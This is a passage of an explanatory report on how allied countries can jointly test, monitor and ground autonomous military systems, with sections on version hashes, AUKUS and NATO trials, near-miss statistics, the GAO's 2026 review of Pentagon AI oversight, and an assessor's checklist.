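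Nation C is unlikely to give Nation B the gun's software, and Nation B may refuse to hand over recordings from its drones. They have at least four ways to test together anyway:

| Method | What stays secret | What the testers lose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each country runs its own simulator and exchanges only positions and actions | Code and training data | Exact timing, because the network adds delays |
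| Nation C lends a sealed computer that runs the gun's software | Code, unless the borrower opens the computer or copies its behaviour by running thousands of tests | Any view of why the gun fired |
| Nation C supplies a simplified model of the gun | Everything except the main rules | The quirks that cause many accidents |
| A laboratory that both countries trust tests the real software | Everything, except from the laboratory | The ability to check the laboratory's work |

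The sealed computer seems the best choice for the gun. For Nation B, knowing when the gun will fire matters more than knowing why, and a simplified model would probably leave out unusual cases. To fix a fault, though, Nation C's engineers would need to look inside, using a recording of what Nation B's drone did.

The Department of Defense's manual on operational testing calls for an independent set of test data that developers never see, so that they can't tune a system to pass. If the gun fires at five of Nation B's recorded dives, Nation C needs those recordings to correct the mistake, but once it has used them, they no longer make a fair test. Nation B could release half its recordings and keep the rest for the retest.

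Both countries also need to know that the software running in the harbour is the version they tested. They can check this with a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the software that changes if any part of the software changes. Nation C can share the hash of the tested version without sharing the software. Nation B can then compare it with the hash the gun reports in service, though Nation B still has to trust the hardware that reports it.

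Secrecy can also be an obstacle within one country. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a US Air Force official told Congress's auditors that industry's proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. An ally would presumably get even less information about such models.

### What joint trials have covered

In April 2023, according to the British government, the AUKUS partners flew a mixed swarm at Upavon in southern England to find and track military vehicles. They retrained some of its AI models in flight and exchanged models between countries. Each retrained model was in effect a new software version that nobody had tested with the others. Later that year, in South Australia, the partners tested robotic ground vehicles while engineers attacked their communications and satellite navigation. That trial was closer to fault injection,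 although the partners published few figures on how the vehicles performed.

Published results from later AUKUS trials cover control, but not how often one country's boat caused another's to do something dangerous. The October 2026 trials off California involved more than 40 technologies. If all of them were systems that could encounter one another, 40 would form 780 pairs, and testing each pair 300 times would take 234,000 trials. The California trials could have tested at most a sample of the possible encounters.

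NATO already tests connections between pairs of systems at its annual Coalition Warrior Interoperability Exercise in Poland. Countries bring command and communications software, and testers check whether one system can use what another sends. A NATO counter-drone exercise, first held in the Netherlands in 2021, connects sensors, jammers and other equipment from many makers. It would be a good place to test the harbour problem, by flying an ally's surveillance drones among the targets and counting how often each system attacks the wrong drone.

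CNAS wants test authorities to certify that autonomous systems work well enough together before they are used. A useful certificate would list the pairings, versions and conditions tested. A general statement that two systems are interoperable could lead a commander to rely on combinations nobody has tested.

### After the systems enter service

Even extensive testing will miss some faults, so the allies have to keep monitoring the systems in service. Each system's logs need to record its detections and classifications, its actions, its software version and mode, and any command to stop. The clocks must also agree, or investigators may blame the wrong machine. If Nation A's clock runs two seconds ahead of Nation B's, and A's boat swerves one second before B's drone dives, the logs will show the boat swerving one second after the dive.

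Updates create the most work. With three versions of every type in the harbour, a new version of one system can meet 33 versions of the other 11 types, so testing it takes 9,900 trials. If all 12 types have four updates a year, they require 475,200 trials a year, more than twice the original programme. Even with one version of each type in service, they would require 158,400 trials a year.

Since nobody will do all of that, a reasonable minimum after any update is to repeat every scenario that ever caused a failure, test every stop function, and recalculate the gain of any feedback loop that includes the updated system. Testers can then run the full 300 trials only on the pairings that the update could affect. Nation A might also install the update on two boats first, so that a fault affects only those two. But until the other boats have it, the harbour contains one more version to test against.

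The allies should decide in advance when to ground a fleet, because its owner will want to keep using it. A shot at a friendly aircraft should ground every system with the same software at once, unless an attack is under way. Near misses are harder to judge, since some will happen by chance. Suppose the boats normally have one unexplained near miss per 1,000 encounters, and the allies count them over 500 encounters:

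| Ground the boats after | Chance of grounding them when nothing has changed | Chance of catching a tenfold rise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 near miss | 39% | 99% |
| 2 near misses | 9% | 96% |
| 3 near misses | 1% | 88% |

Waiting for a second near miss before withdrawing unarmed boats from service looks sensible. Before the boats return, the allies could require that the cause be identified and corrected and that the boats complete a new set of clean trials. For the gun, they could switch to requiring approval for each shot instead of withdrawing it, because the harbour would lose its protection without it.

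Sharing reports helps countries recognise faults that are too rare for one country to identify alone. Suppose a flaw causes a near miss once in 1,000 encounters, and each of the three countries has 300 encounters a year. Any one country has less than a 4% chance of seeing at least two of these near misses in a year, and may well dismiss a single one as a fluke. If the countries pool their reports, the chance of seeing at least two rises to about 23%.

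Governments have reasons to keep such reports secret, because they may reveal a weakness to an enemy or embarrass a service. A short report could leave out most sensitive details and still give the time, versions, modes, distances and actions. Civil aviation also protects people who report. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American pilots and controllers, who can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation if they report it promptly.

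### The auditors' review of October 2026

Checking systems after they enter service takes staff and money, which the Pentagon has not fully provided. GAO, Congress's audit office, reviewed how the Pentagon applies the six tenets for responsible AI it adopted in 2021. The topics they cover include oversight, verification, real-time monitoring and cooperation with allies. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that between June and August 2025, GAO asked ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each.

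Officials on four of the ten projects said the requirements were not aligned with the tenets. Officials on seven projects expected someone to monitor the outputs continuously after deployment, and those on the other three did not know whether anyone would. Nine of the organisations had at least begun to set up oversight bodies.

The answers show that development can begin before anyone has settled who will monitor the system in service, and adding the necessary logs later may be expensive. They don't show that any of the systems was unsafe, and ten cases can't show how common such gaps are among the department's 378 reported AI projects. Even if GAO had picked the ten at random, four out of ten would fit a true share anywhere between about 12% and 74%. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets come from a memo and are not binding instructions.

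The office that should help had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI were unfinished. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials in four organisations said collaboration could have eased problems they had during that gap. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staffing, but had done neither by 22 October.

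Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has argued that the danger of moving too slowly outweighs "the impacts of imperfect alignment". Delay does carry risk when an adversary is fielding its own systems. But the Pentagon chose its approach to responsible AI partly to speed adoption, because it expected troops to use a system sooner if they trusted it. Fixing a fault found in testing is also usually quicker than grounding a fleet after an accident.

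### A checklist for assessors

An assessor who hears that a system is governable can break that down into narrower claims and ask for evidence of each:

| Claim | Evidence to demand | Sign that it is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It stays within its limits | Numerical limits, with test results at and beyond each one | Limits such as "operates safely", which no test could show it had broken |
| Its users will notice unintended behaviour | Catch and false-alarm rates measured with real crews | Accuracy figures for the software alone |
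| They can stop it in time | The slowest stopping times under injected faults, next to the time it takes to do harm | An average time, or just a diagram of the switch |
| It is safe when it loses contact | A trial in which every nearby system lost contact at once | A test of one machine on an empty range |
| It works with allies' systems | A list of pairings, versions and conditions, with the number of trials for each | Proof only that messages get through |
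| An ally can make it hold fire | A record of the ally's own officer doing so, with the ally's own radio and keys | An agreement that nobody has tried out |
| Its supplier can't disable it | An independent check of how updates and commands reach it | Only a clause in the contract |
| The version in service is the tested one | Matching hashes, and test results newer than the last update | Test reports without version numbers |
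| Its owners learn from incidents | Logs with synchronised clocks, and a near-miss report that led to a change | A year of service without a single report |
| Somebody will keep watching it | A named office with staff, a budget and a written rule for grounding | Officials who answer "don't know" |
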